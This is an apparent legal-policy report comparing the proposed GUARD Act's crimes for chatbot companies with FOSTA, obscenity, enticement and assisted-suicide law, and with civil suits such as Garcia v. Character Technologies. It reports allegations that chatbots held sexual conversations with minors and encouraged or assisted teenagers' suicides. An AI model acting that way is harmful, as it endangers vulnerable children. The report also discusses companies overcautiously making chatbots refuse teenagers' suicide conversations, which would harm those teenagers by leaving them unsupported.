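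Prosecutors have already charged a user of an AI model under this law. In *United States v. Anderegg* (2024), they charged a Wisconsin man under sections 1466A and 1470, alleging that he had made obscene pictures of children with the image generator Stable Diffusion and sent some to a 15-year-old boy. They did not charge the model's developer. The man was an obvious person to accuse of knowing what the pictures showed, because he had allegedly typed the prompts and chosen what to send.

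A company whose chatbot, on its own, sent a child such a picture would be harder to convict. The statute punishes someone who "knowingly produces" or distributes a depiction, and the company's staff may never have seen this one. A company that kept an image tool running after repeated reports of such pictures would have a weaker defense. It would know what kind of picture to expect, but not the particular picture, just as the moderator in the earlier example would not know the chatbot's next message.

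### Felonies for people and a fine for companies

Congress created the enticement offense in 1996 with a maximum of ten years in prison. It has raised the penalty three times since, and ten years is now the minimum. The defendant in *Dwinells* received 51 months under an earlier version of the law.

For companies, the fines matter more. All three existing crimes are felonies, so a company would face a default maximum fine of $500,000, twice the GUARD Act's. The chapter of title 18 that contains sections 1466A and 1470 also requires a convicted defendant to forfeit the proceeds of the crime, and the government can take property used to commit it. Read literally, this rule might cover a company's servers or even its model, although a judge would probably resist taking a product with millions of lawful users. The GUARD Act has no forfeiture provision.

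A lighter penalty makes sense for recklessness, because a reckless company has not chosen to send anything to a particular child. It is harder to justify when the company knows what its chatbot is sending. An adult who knowingly sends one obscene story to a 14-year-old faces up to ten years in prison, while an executive who knows that a chatbot sends such stories to thousands of 14-year-olds, and keeps it online, would face only a fine under the GUARD Act. The bill would leave the existing felonies in place, so prosecutors could still bring those charges if they found an employee who knew enough to be guilty. They might also offer to drop a weak felony charge in exchange for a guilty plea to the new offense.

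### No known federal charges against a chatbot company

As of early December 2026, federal prosecutors are not publicly known to have charged a chatbot company under any of these three statutes. The Justice Department also does not appear to have said publicly whether it thinks they apply to a chatbot's conversations with minors.

Prosecutors often use the enticement law, section 2422. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement records, lists 288 prosecutions under it in a partial count for the 2026 fiscal year, compared with 12 under section 1470.

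The closest federal step was probably civil. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent the Justice Department a complaint about My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) refers to alleged "risks and harms to young users" but does not describe them. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) explains that the agency has to refer a case when it wants civil penalties or when a company has violated an earlier settlement, so the referral does not suggest that anyone was considering criminal charges. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter later asked publicly what had happened to the complaint, according to AllMind AI's *FTC commissioner questions status of Snap AI chatbot complaint*.

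State officials have been more willing to talk about crimes. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that 42 attorneys general warned Character.AI and other companies in December 2025 that they could face criminal as well as civil liability. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in 2026, though it concerns a shooting at Florida State University, not sexual content. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder." Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that he has since asked for a law imposing heavy fines on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, which may mean he doubts that existing law is enough.

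## FOSTA, the 2018 federal crime for website operators

In the 2010s Congress heard a similar complaint about websites that carried advertisements for sex, including sex with children. It responded by passing the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA, which became law on April 11, 2018. FOSTA created a federal crime for people who run online services, and part of that crime depends on "reckless disregard". It is the closest precedent for the GUARD Act's two offenses.

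According to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, Craigslist closed its "adult" section in 2010 after 17 state attorneys general objected to it. Buyers and sellers then moved to Backpage. Trafficking survivors sued sites that carried sex advertisements and lost, because Section 230 protected the sites from liability for text that advertisers had written. FOSTA removed that protection for some civil suits and state prosecutions. Federal prosecutors did not need the change, and federal agents seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law.

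### Intent first, then recklessness

FOSTA created the crime in section 2421A of title 18, which has a basic and an aggravated form. A person commits the basic offense by owning, managing or operating an online service "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person". The maximum sentence for the basic offense is 10 years in prison.

The aggravated offense carries up to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove every element of the basic offense, including intent, and also that the defendant either promoted or facilitated the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregarded the fact that the conduct contributed to sex trafficking. Federal law defines sex trafficking as commercial sex that involves force, fraud, coercion or a person under 18. Recklessness can therefore increase the sentence of someone who committed the basic felony, but it is not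 enough on its own for a conviction.

Suppose the owner of a general classifieds site would prefer to have no sex advertisements. The police warn her that traffickers are using her dating section, but she never gets around to acting. She may well be reckless about trafficking, but she does not intend to promote prostitution, so she has not committed either form of the offense. If FOSTA had followed the GUARD Act's pattern and made it a crime to run a site in reckless disregard of the fact that it advertises trafficked children, she would probably be guilty.

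The main sex-trafficking statute, section 1591, gives recklessness a larger role. As quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Sex Trafficking*, it covers acts such as knowingly recruiting, transporting, advertising or soliciting a person. The defendant must act "knowing, or in reckless disregard of the fact," that someone will use force or fraud to make the person engage in commercial sex, or that the person is under 18 and will be made to do so. A trafficker who ignores signs that a girl is 16 can therefore go to prison for at least 10 years without being sure of her age.

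This is closer to the GUARD Act, because recklessness about one fact can complete the crime. But the trafficker has also knowingly recruited or sold a person for sex, which is illegal almost everywhere in the United States at any age. A GUARD Act defendant has offered the public a chatbot, which is an ordinary and lawful business.

Section 1591 also makes an exception for advertising, where prosecutors must prove knowledge rather than recklessness. Congress seems to have been more careful where the crime consisted of publishing words. The GUARD Act accepts recklessness throughout, even though it is almost entirely about words.

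| Offense | Act | Intent or knowledge that prosecutors must always prove | What recklessness can cover | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSTA, basic | Running an online service | Intent to promote or facilitate prostitution | Nothing | 10 years |
| FOSTA, aggravated by trafficking | Running an online service | The same intent | That the conduct contributed to sex trafficking | 25 years |
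| Section 1591 | Recruiting, transporting or advertising a person, among other acts, or profiting from a trafficking venture | Knowledge of what the defendant is doing | The coercion or the victim's age, except for advertising | Life |
| GUARD Act | Making a chatbot publicly available | None about the harm | What the chatbot does with minors | $250,000 fine |

If the senators had copied FOSTA and required an intent to promote sexual conversations with children, the crime would have been nearly useless against the companies they had in mind, because hardly any chatbot company would have that intent. The GUARD Act's lower mental-state requirement is the main reason its offenses could be enforced against those companies, and it is easier to defend because the offenses carry no prison term.

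### Two known prosecutions by early 2021

Prosecutors first charged the basic offense in June 2019, in the Oklahoma case *United States v. Palms*. The judge acquitted the defendant on that count before it reached the jury.

The second defendant was Wilhan Martono, who ran CityXGuide and several related sites. He had registered some of the domain names two days after the government seized Backpage. In June 2020 a grand jury indicted him on 28 counts, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney's Office Shuts Down Website Promoting Prostitution and Sex Trafficking*. Only one count was under FOSTA, and most of the others were for money laundering. He pleaded guilty in August 2021 to the FOSTA count and to a racketeering conspiracy. A judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $15 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *CityXGuide Owner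 Sentenced to 8+ Years in Prison for Reckless Disregard* (2022).

Martono's case included clear evidence of both intent and recklessness. The sites let advertisers pick from a list of "intimate activities", which is good evidence of intent. Federal, state and local police had also sent Martono many emails saying that traffickers were using the sites, and he kept them running. His terms of use forbade advertisements for illegal services, but that did not protect him. A chatbot company that had received similar warnings about sexual conversations with 13-year-olds would struggle to deny that it was reckless. Its product might contain no evidence of intent, but the GUARD Act would not require prosecutors to prove intent.

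The GAO counted at least 11 federal cases from 2014 through 2020 against people who controlled sites in the online sex market, not including *Palms*. Only Martono's case included an aggravated FOSTA charge. Justice Department officials said prosecutors had rarely used the law because it was new and they had already succeeded with racketeering and money-laundering charges. The officials saw reasons to use FOSTA in future, since it carries a 25-year maximum sentence and a conviction is more likely when a jury has several charges to consider.

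Victims had received nothing under the new section by March 2021. Prosecutors had not sought restitution, and a court had dismissed the only civil suit, in which one person asked for $26 million. Prosecutors later looked for people advertised on CityXGuide so that they could request compensation at Martono's sentencing, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney Seeking Victims Advertised on CityXGuide.com*.

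Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible for the report, told Filter that FOSTA "didn't create a wave of new federal prosecutions", but that it might be premature to conclude the law was of little use. No agency appears to have published a later count of these prosecutions. The Human Trafficking Legal Center found a record 371 federal civil trafficking cases in 2025, up from 304 in 2024, but these figures cover civil suits under trafficking law in general, including forced-labor cases.

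Seven years after FOSTA passed, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which had wanted a tougher law, concluded in *Lessons Learned from FOSTA-SESTA* that the law "has not accomplished what it set out to do". The group blames both concessions to technology companies during drafting and courts that applied the law too narrowly.

The reasons FOSTA went unused might not apply to the GUARD Act. Prosecutors could ignore FOSTA because older laws already worked against the operators of sex-advertising sites. Existing laws on enticement and obscenity apply poorly to chatbot companies, so prosecutors would have fewer alternatives to the GUARD Act. But FOSTA's long maximum sentence was one of its main attractions, and the GUARD Act has no comparable sentence.

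### How websites responded

FOSTA had its clearest effects on services that prosecutors never charged. Two days after Congress passed the bill, Craigslist closed its entire personal ads section, including categories unrelated to sex, and cited FOSTA as the reason. It also removed its "therapeutic services" section, so Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, lost the ads that brought him clients. One organization canceled an electronic tool that would have let sex workers report violence.

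FOSTA's effect on the sex market is harder to isolate. Many operators moved their servers and domain registrations overseas, and the remaining business spread across many smaller sites. The GAO declined to attribute these changes to FOSTA because authorities had seized Backpage in the same week. The FBI then found it much harder to identify victims and traffickers, partly because Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information and foreign sites often did not. The closure of Craigslist's personal ads is easier to attribute to FOSTA because it came about two weeks before the seizure.

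Private plaintiffs also used FOSTA in ways that critics found absurd. Techdirt's *DOJ Finally Uses FOSTA, Over Two Years Later* criticizes "nuisance lawsuits" against the email service Mailchimp and the software company Salesforce, which had supplied Backpage. The GUARD Act gives private plaintiffs no right to sue, so it would not lead directly to such suits.

### How a narrow reading saved the law

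Koszyk, Human Rights Watch, the Internet Archive, the Woodhull Freedom Foundation and Alex Andrews challenged FOSTA in June 2018. Woodhull advocates for sex workers' health and safety, and Andrews had created a website where sex workers warn each other about violent clients. The plaintiffs objected mainly to the word "facilitate", which ordinarily means "make easier". Andrews's site included information about payment processors, which arguably makes prostitution easier.

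The plaintiffs relied on the overbreadth doctrine, which lets a court strike down a law that prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it can legitimately prohibit. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the challenge in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States of America* (Millett, 2023) because it decided that the statute covers much less than the plaintiffs feared.

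Judge Patricia Millett read "promote or facilitate" to mean "aid or abet". In criminal law, "promoting prostitution" has long meant recruiting prostitutes, finding them premises or soliciting customers for them. Two weeks earlier, in *United States v. Hansen*, the Supreme Court had treated "facilitation" as another name for aiding and abetting. FOSTA also refers to the prostitution "of another person", which suggests helping with a particular person's prostitution, not discussing prostitution in general. And when a statute has two fairly possible readings, courts should choose the one that keeps it constitutional.

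On this reading, FOSTA covers operators who intend to help with the crime of prostitution, not people who argue for legalizing it, give sex workers safety advice or preserve old web pages. The First Amendment does not protect speech that is an integral part of a crime.

The EFF, whose lawyers helped represent the plaintiffs, welcomed the narrower law but thought the opinion left many questions unanswered for online intermediaries. The law professor Eric Goldman adds in *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA's Constitutionality By Narrowing It* (2023) that a constitutional law is not necessarily a good one. The ruling came more than five years after Craigslist closed its personal ads. A company responding to the GUARD Act in its first months would have to rely on the text, without knowing how a court might later narrow it.

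One part of *Woodhull* would help defend the GUARD Act. The plaintiffs argued that "reckless disregard" was too vague for a criminal law, and the court answered that the phrase has a settled meaning, citing the Model Penal Code's definition. Reason Foundation objects that the GUARD Act's criminal liability "rests on a vague standard", and *Woodhull* is a good answer to that objection as it applies to the mental state. The ruling also makes a court more likely to apply the Code's definition to the bill, under which a company would be guilty only if someone there had noticed the risk. However, other appeals courts do not have to follow *Woodhull*, and it does not settle whether a word like "erotically" is clear enough.

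The rest of the court's reasoning would be hard to apply to the GUARD Act. The court could treat FOSTA as a law about accomplices because FOSTA requires an operator to intend to help other people commit a crime. When a chatbot sends a child a sexual story, the company is usually not helping a human criminal, and the GUARD Act does not require the company to intend that the story be sent. If the Act's offenses covered protected speech, a court would have to find another way to narrow them.

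### Users' posts and a company's own chatbot

Users wrote Craigslist's personal ads, and checking each one for hidden prostitution would have been slow and unreliable. Closing the section was the only response certain to work. A chatbot company has more options because its own product generates the text. It can retrain the model, filter the output and test the result before launch. In SAFE-Teen, adding a single instruction prevented most of the romantic and sexual failures. This greater control makes it fairer to hold a chatbot company responsible, and it weakens the prediction that companies would react to the GUARD Act as websites reacted to FOSTA.

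The prediction is still plausible for general assistants. The Disruptive Competition Project, which argues the technology industry's side, expects companies to limit what their products do "rather than invest in better safety measures". A large developer probably earns little from romantic role-play or from conversations with unhappy teenagers, so it might drop both, much as Craigslist dropped its personal ads. Some of these limits would be welcome, but a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide with anyone under 18 would be safe from prosecution and might leave a teenager with nobody to talk to late at night. Companion apps could not drop such conversations as easily, because their product is the relationship with the chatbot.

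The two laws also differ in their penalties. Website owners who misjudged what FOSTA allowed risked 10 or 25 years in prison, along with state charges and civil suits. The GUARD Act's offenses carry only a fine, which should worry companies less, but they require a less culpable state of mind, which would put many more companies at some risk.

Of FOSTA's effects, the move overseas may be the most likely to recur under the GUARD Act. Anyone can download a capable open-weight model and run a companion app from another country. The GUARD Act's crimes have no exception for foreign operators, but American prosecutors would face the same slow evidence requests and extradition problems they already face with foreign advertising sites. Some teenagers would probably end up on these foreign apps if the large American services shut them out.

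## State crimes of encouraging or assisting suicide

Federal law has no general crime of encouraging suicide, so the nearest comparison for the GUARD Act's violence offense is state law. States have prosecuted people over someone else's suicide since at least 1816, occasionally for words alone. But the defendant has usually dealt with the victim directly, and the victim has usually died.

### Assisting, encouraging and causing

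States use three kinds of law, and Arizona's manslaughter statute now contains all of them. Under the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2665* (2026), a person commits manslaughter by recklessly causing a death or by intentionally providing the physical means for a suicide. An adult who knows that a minor intends to die by suicide also commits manslaughter by intentionally giving the minor advice or encouragement that the minor uses to do so. The provision on minors is new, and the governor signed the bill on April 13, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *Arizona House Bill 2665* (2026).

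Laws against assisting suicide are the most common, and around 40 states have one. Counts differ because some statutes cover only physical help and others also cover speech. Washington's law makes it a felony to knowingly cause or aid another person's suicide attempt, according to the Lozier Institute, which opposes assisted dying. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Fewer states punish encouraging a suicide than assisting one. California makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, and Mississippi has a similar law with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. Montana punishes anyone who purposely aids or solicits a suicide, even if the other person survives. Its law resembles the Model Penal Code, under which soliciting a suicide is a serious felony if it causes a suicide or an attempt and a misdemeanor if it does not.

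California's law matters most for chatbots because OpenAI and Character.AI have their headquarters there, but it would be hard to use against them. In a 1988 civil case, the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records argued that the singer and his record company had violated the law. A California appeals court rejected that argument because the crime requires active and intentional participation in the events leading to the suicide, and selling the same song to everyone did not meet that standard. A chatbot is more personal than a record because it replies to the individual user, but the company would still have to intend the suicide to be guilty.

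Other prosecutors rely on ordinary homicide law. Massachusetts had no statute against encouraging or assisting suicide when its best-known case arose, so prosecutors charged involuntary manslaughter, which in that state means causing a death through wanton or reckless conduct.

### The man who posed as a nurse

William Melchert-Dinkel, of Faribault, Minnesota, searched suicide websites for people who wanted to die. He posed as a suicidal young female nurse, offered sympathy and practical advice, and falsely promised to die too. Mark Drybrough, a 32-year-old in England, killed himself in 2005 after weeks of these messages. Nadia Kajouji, a 19-year-old student in Canada, did so in 2008.

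Minnesota law allowed up to 15 years in prison for anyone who "intentionally advises, encourages, or assists" another person's suicide. A trial judge found that Melchert-Dinkel had intentionally advised and encouraged both victims, and convicted him on two counts. His intent was never seriously in doubt, and the appeal was about whether the state could punish his words.

In *State of Minnesota vs. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the state argued that the First Amendment did not protect Melchert-Dinkel's messages because they were part of a crime. The Minnesota Supreme Court disagreed, because suicide is not a crime in Minnesota, England or Canada. The state also could not call the messages part of the crime of assisting suicide. The statute did not require any physical help, so that argument was circular and would have justified punishing the words on the ground that the statute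 punished them. The court also rejected an argument based on fraud, because Melchert-Dinkel had gained nothing of material value from his constant lies.

The state could still win by showing that the law was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny. Preserving life was plainly such an interest, so the result depended on how broadly the verbs "assist", "encourage" and "advise" reached. The court upheld the ban on assisting because it read "assist" to mean providing someone with what they need to commit suicide, and because the statute's reference to "another" limited the ban to help aimed at a particular person. It struck out "encourage" and "advise" because they could mean no more than giving someone courage or informing them, required no direct causal link to a death, and could cover a general conversation about whether suicide is ever justified.

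The court sent the case back because the trial judge had not decided whether Melchert-Dinkel had *assisted* anyone. Justice Alan Page agreed about the two deleted verbs but dissented from sending the case back. He thought that assistance required something concrete, such as supplying materials, and that the majority's reading let the state punish pure speech as assistance. The trial judge then convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting Drybrough's suicide and attempting to assist Kajouji's. An appeals court later reversed the second conviction because Kajouji had not used his advice.

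Page's argument has some support, since the majority expressly said that instructing a person in suicide methods could be assistance. Oddly, this means that for a chatbot in Minnesota, discussing methods with a boy, as Adam Raine's parents say ChatGPT did, is closer to a crime than telling him that he would be better off dead. The GUARD Act's verbs nearly reverse which of the two is closer to a crime.

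A corporation can commit the Minnesota crime. In 2015 a jury convicted Final Exit Network, a nonprofit that supports people who want to end their lives, of assisting a woman's suicide, and the judge imposed the maximum fine of $30,000. The prosecution could attribute the volunteers' acts and intent to the organization because they had dealt directly with the woman and meant to help her die. A prosecutor could not do this with the output of a language model.

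### Manslaughter by telephone

Michelle Carter was 17 and her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, was 18 when he died by suicide in Massachusetts in July 2014. They had rarely met in person and communicated mostly by text, often about his wish to die. At first Carter urged him to get professional help. In the last weeks she helped him plan, reassured him that his family would accept his death, and scolded him for putting it off. On the night he died, they spoke by phone for more than 80 minutes. Partway through the attempt, he became frightened and stopped. Carter told him to go back, stayed on the phone listening, and did not call anyone.

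No one recorded the calls. The main evidence of what Carter said was a text she sent a friend two months later, saying his death was her fault. She waived her right to a jury, and a juvenile court judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in June 2017.

The judge found that Carter's conduct from June 30 to July 12 was wanton or reckless, but that it had not caused Roy's death, because until that night Roy was acting on his own plan. Roy broke what the judge called the "chain of self-causation" when he stopped, and Carter's instruction to go back started a new chain. The conviction therefore depended on that instruction, which she gave to someone whose fears she knew well.

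In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld Carter's conviction. The court called causation in a suicide "an incredibly complex inquiry" but thought the judge could find that Carter had overpowered Roy's will. She was his closest confidant, perhaps his only one, and had pressed him for weeks to keep his promise to die. Her mental state was the easier issue, because in Massachusetts a defendant is reckless if she knew of the danger or if a reasonable person would have recognized it, and the judge had found that Carter knew.

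The court's conclusion on speech was nearly the opposite of the Minnesota court's. It reasoned that manslaughter is a crime even though suicide is not, and that Carter committed manslaughter through her words. It added that the conviction would stand even under strict scrutiny, because it punished only pressure that overcame a vulnerable person's will to live. The court distinguished her case from a family's conversation with a terminally ill adult and from general debate about suicide.

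The Minnesota judges might have found some of this reasoning circular too, since Carter's crime also consisted largely of speaking. The better answer is that manslaughter law covers causing death by any means and was not written to control speech. That answer does not work for the GUARD Act, because its violence offense is defined by what a chatbot communicates.

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review Carter's case in January 2020. She served less than a year of a 15-month jail term. Her lawyers had argued that nobody could have known manslaughter law covered words, and the state court pointed to an 1816 case in which a prisoner had urged the man in the next cell to kill himself. The jury acquitted the prisoner, but the judge had instructed them that such advice could be homicide.

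### Intent, causation and a death

The table compares the state laws with the GUARD Act's violence offense.

| Law | Conduct | Mental state | Result required | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Causing or aiding a suicide attempt | Knowledge | An attempt | 5 years |
| Minnesota, since 2014 | Assisting a suicide | Intent | A death, with a lower maximum for an attempt | 15 years |
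| Arizona, 2026 provision | An adult's advice or encouragement to a minor | Intent, and knowledge that the minor plans to die | A death in which the minor used the advice or encouragement | 12.5 years for a first felony |
| Massachusetts manslaughter | Causing a death | Wanton or reckless conduct | A death that the defendant caused | 20 years |
| GUARD Act | Offering the public a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide or self-injury, among other acts | Knowledge or reckless disregard | None beyond the chatbot's conduct | $250,000 fine |

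The states mostly require intent or knowledge, and Massachusetts, which accepts recklessness, requires proof that the defendant caused a death. The GUARD Act requires neither intent nor a death. Carter's texts from the weeks before Roy died were not manslaughter because they had not caused his death. If a chatbot sent similar texts to a 16-year-old, and the company knew that it did this to minors, the company would already have committed the federal offense.

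The defendant's role is also different. Melchert-Dinkel and Carter wrote to people whose troubles they knew in detail, whereas the people at a chatbot company may never have heard of the child.

The federal offense protects only minors, so it would not cover a chatbot that sent the same messages to Roy, Kajouji or Drybrough, who were all adults.

In principle, a state could charge a chatbot company with homicide. In 2007, Massachusetts indicted an epoxy supplier, Powers Fasteners, for involuntary manslaughter after part of a Boston tunnel ceiling fell on a car and killed a passenger. Prosecutors alleged that the company had known its product was unsuitable and had failed to say so, but they later dropped the charge as part of a settlement. The maximum fine for a company convicted of manslaughter was $1,000 at the time, and the legislature raised it to $250,000 in 2018. The GUARD Act sets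 the same maximum for offenses that don't require a death.

Prosecutors would have better records in a chatbot case than in Carter's, because the service stores the conversation. But they would have to show that the chatbot's words overcame the teenager's will, and that the company's recklessness in offering the chatbot led to those words. They might be able to prove the first point, since a companion chatbot could well be a lonely teenager's closest confidant, as Carter was Roy's. The company might also invoke Section 230 against a state charge.

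### State bills on chatbots and suicide

Since January 1, 2026, the New Hampshire General Court's criminal statute *Endangering Welfare of Child or Incompetent* has explicitly covered operators of online services, including AI chat programs. An operator commits a misdemeanor if a communication directed to a child is meant to encourage, solicit or recommend that the child "imminently engage in" suicide, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct, drug use or violence. The law also covers asking a child to take part in making sexual images, conduct that the Senate committee dropped from the GUARD Act. A matching civil provision makes the operator liable to the child or a parent.

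The required mental state makes the criminal provision nearly useless against a company like Character.AI. The operator must know, when it directs the communication to the child, that "the communication is made with the intent" to encourage one of these acts. A chatbot has no intent that the law recognizes, and the company usually does not know about the message. The provision fits a person who deliberately sets up a chatbot to harm children. It exempts chat programs that are part of a video game, a film or a "similar interactive experience", and a role-play service might try to claim that exemption.

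Arizona's new provision has a similar limit, even though its definition of a directed communication includes texts and social media posts. It applies to "a person who is at least eighteen years of age", which suggests a human being. Even if the provision covered companies, OpenAI, founded in 2015, would not yet meet the age requirement. *HB 2665* (2026), a legislative summary from the Arizona House of Representatives, lists a prison term of 3 to 12.5 years for a first offender, a penalty that also makes little sense for a company.

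A much harsher Tennessee bill, Senator Becky Massey's SB 1493, would have made it a Class A felony, punishable by 15 to 60 years in prison, to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide. Because the crime was training the AI, it would have applied mainly to developers, not to those who offered the chatbot to the public. The National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) found the suicide provision uncontroversial but warned that other parts would criminalize ordinary features of almost every major chatbot.

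The legislature replaced the felony with a study. The *Research Plan* (2026) of the state's Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR) schedules the final report for January 2027. Legislators also replaced a second bill's ban with a study. That bill would have banned offering minors a chatbot that *could* encourage them to harm themselves. This wording was even broader than "poses a risk" and would have covered every general model.

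A third Tennessee proposal was closer to existing suicide law. LegiList's *SB 1815* (2026) describes a new felony of "coercive suicide" for people who intentionally encourage someone they know to be suicidal, with a parallel offense for the owners of certain AI systems. The bill was in a Senate committee in March, and TACIR does not list it among the chatbot bills that became law. The ABA Journal notes that Texas has banned using AI to encourage self-harm, but the state enforces the ban through civil penalties.

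### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's criminal investigation into OpenAI, announced on April 21, 2026, relies on accomplice law. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), from the Florida Attorney General's Office, explains that anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime in Florida can be as guilty as the person who commits it. The accused gunman in the Florida State University shooting had asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest and how many victims it took to attract media attention, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). The office later extended its inquiry to the murders of two University of South Florida doctoral students.

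This theory works only if someone else committed a crime, so it would fail in a suicide case for the same reason that Minnesota's first argument failed against Melchert-Dinkel. Sewell Setzer lived in Florida, where a prosecutor bringing charges over his death would probably use a separate statute that treats deliberately assisting "self-murder" as manslaughter. To prove that the assistance was deliberate, the prosecutor would again have to show that a person at the company meant to help.

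Even in the shooting case, an accomplice normally has to intend that the crime happen. Uthmeier's investigators seem to be looking for evidence of what people at OpenAI knew. They subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, along with organization charts and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. WLRN reported that Uthmeier said in September that his office was examining how much executives had known, and asked, "What intentionality was there?"

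At the same event he proposed a law that would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that the law would apply to companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training or safety settings, and that courts could appoint a monitor or suspend a company's business in the state. Suspension would deter a large developer far more than a $250,000 fine. Nobody had drafted the bill by then, and the legislature's next regular session begins in March 2027.

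Uthmeier's next reported step was a late-September motion in a different case, the civil suit that Florida filed against OpenAI on June 1 (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). As of early December 2026, Florida is not publicly known to have charged OpenAI or anyone who works there with a crime.

### The British offense

English law avoids the problem that Minnesota's court had with "encourage", because Britain has no First Amendment and a court there would not strike out a verb for covering too much speech. Suicide has not been a crime in England since 1961, but intentionally encouraging or assisting one still carries up to 14 years in prison, whether or not anyone attempts it. Section 184 of the Online Safety Act 2023 added a similar crime for serious self-harm, with a maximum of five years. The defendant must communicate something capable of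 encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, and intend it to do so. Nobody has to be hurt, and the defendant need not have a particular person in mind.

In July 2025 a court in Leicester sentenced Tyler Webb, who had used the messaging app Telegram to urge a vulnerable woman to injure and then kill herself. She survived. Prosecutors described the case as the first of its kind under section 184. Someone who used a chatbot to send the same messages would presumably also be guilty, but a company whose chatbot produced them unprompted probably would not be, because section 184 requires intent and has no equivalent of "reckless disregard".

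Britain regulates the companies separately, through safety duties in the same Act. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for failing to deal with illegal content, which includes encouragement of suicide. In November 2024 Ofcom said that these duties cover AI tools that search the web and chatbots that users create and share, as on Character.AI. The duties did not cover chatbots that only talk privately with one user and don't search the web. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap.

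## Lawsuits against chatbot companies under existing civil law

Families have been suing chatbot companies since 2024, and at least ten states have also sued. By December 1, 2026, OpenAI alone faced 33 coordinated cases in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most of the families' claims do not require proof that anyone at the company knew what the chatbot was doing. But families must prove that the chatbot caused harm, which a prosecutor under the GUARD Act would not have to do.

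### What a plaintiff has to prove

Families usually bring several claims at once and need to win only one. The table only outlines the main claims because the details vary by state. The last row, included for comparison, is the only one that requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

| Claim | What the plaintiff or prosecutor must prove | What the company must have known |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The chatbot is a product, its design was unreasonably dangerous, and the design caused the harm | Nothing |
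| Failure to warn | The company did not adequately warn of a danger, and a warning would have prevented the harm | The danger, unless the science of the time could have revealed it |
| Negligence | The company had a duty to take reasonable care and did not, and this caused the harm | Nothing, if a reasonable company would have foreseen the risk |
| Wrongful death | A death, and one of the claims above | Whatever that claim requires |
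| Unfair or deceptive practices | The company misled consumers or treated them unfairly; private plaintiffs must also prove a loss | Usually nothing |
| GUARD Act, violence offense | The company offers the public a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors to harm themselves or others | That the chatbot does this, or a serious risk that it does |

Most of the suits against OpenAI are in California, which has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers. The California Supreme Court adopted that rule in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

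The difference between civil and criminal fault matters most for careless companies. If a company never tested its assistant and nobody there suspected a problem, it is probably not guilty under the GUARD Act, but a civil jury could find it negligent for not testing. A company that tested its assistant, found a fault and fixed it could still be liable for a defective design if a child died and a safer design was feasible.

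Causation is usually the weakest part of a civil case about a suicide. Courts long treated suicide as the victim's own act, which broke the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. In Florida, a defendant generally has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has taken custody of the person, as a hospital does. Families suing chatbot companies also have to persuade a jury that the chatbot contributed substantially to the death of someone who was often already ill or unhappy.

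### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her lawyers describe the case as the country's first wrongful death suit of its kind against an AI company. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida took Garcia's allegations as true because she was ruling on the defendants' request to dismiss the case, and no court ever decided whether they were true.

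Garcia alleged that her son, Sewell Setzer, downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly to chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some conversations were sexual, and one chatbot asked him to stay faithful to it. Within months he had withdrawn to his room and quit the school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. Sewell's parents confiscated his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it, told the chatbot that he could "come home right now", received an encouraging reply, and died by suicide moments later.

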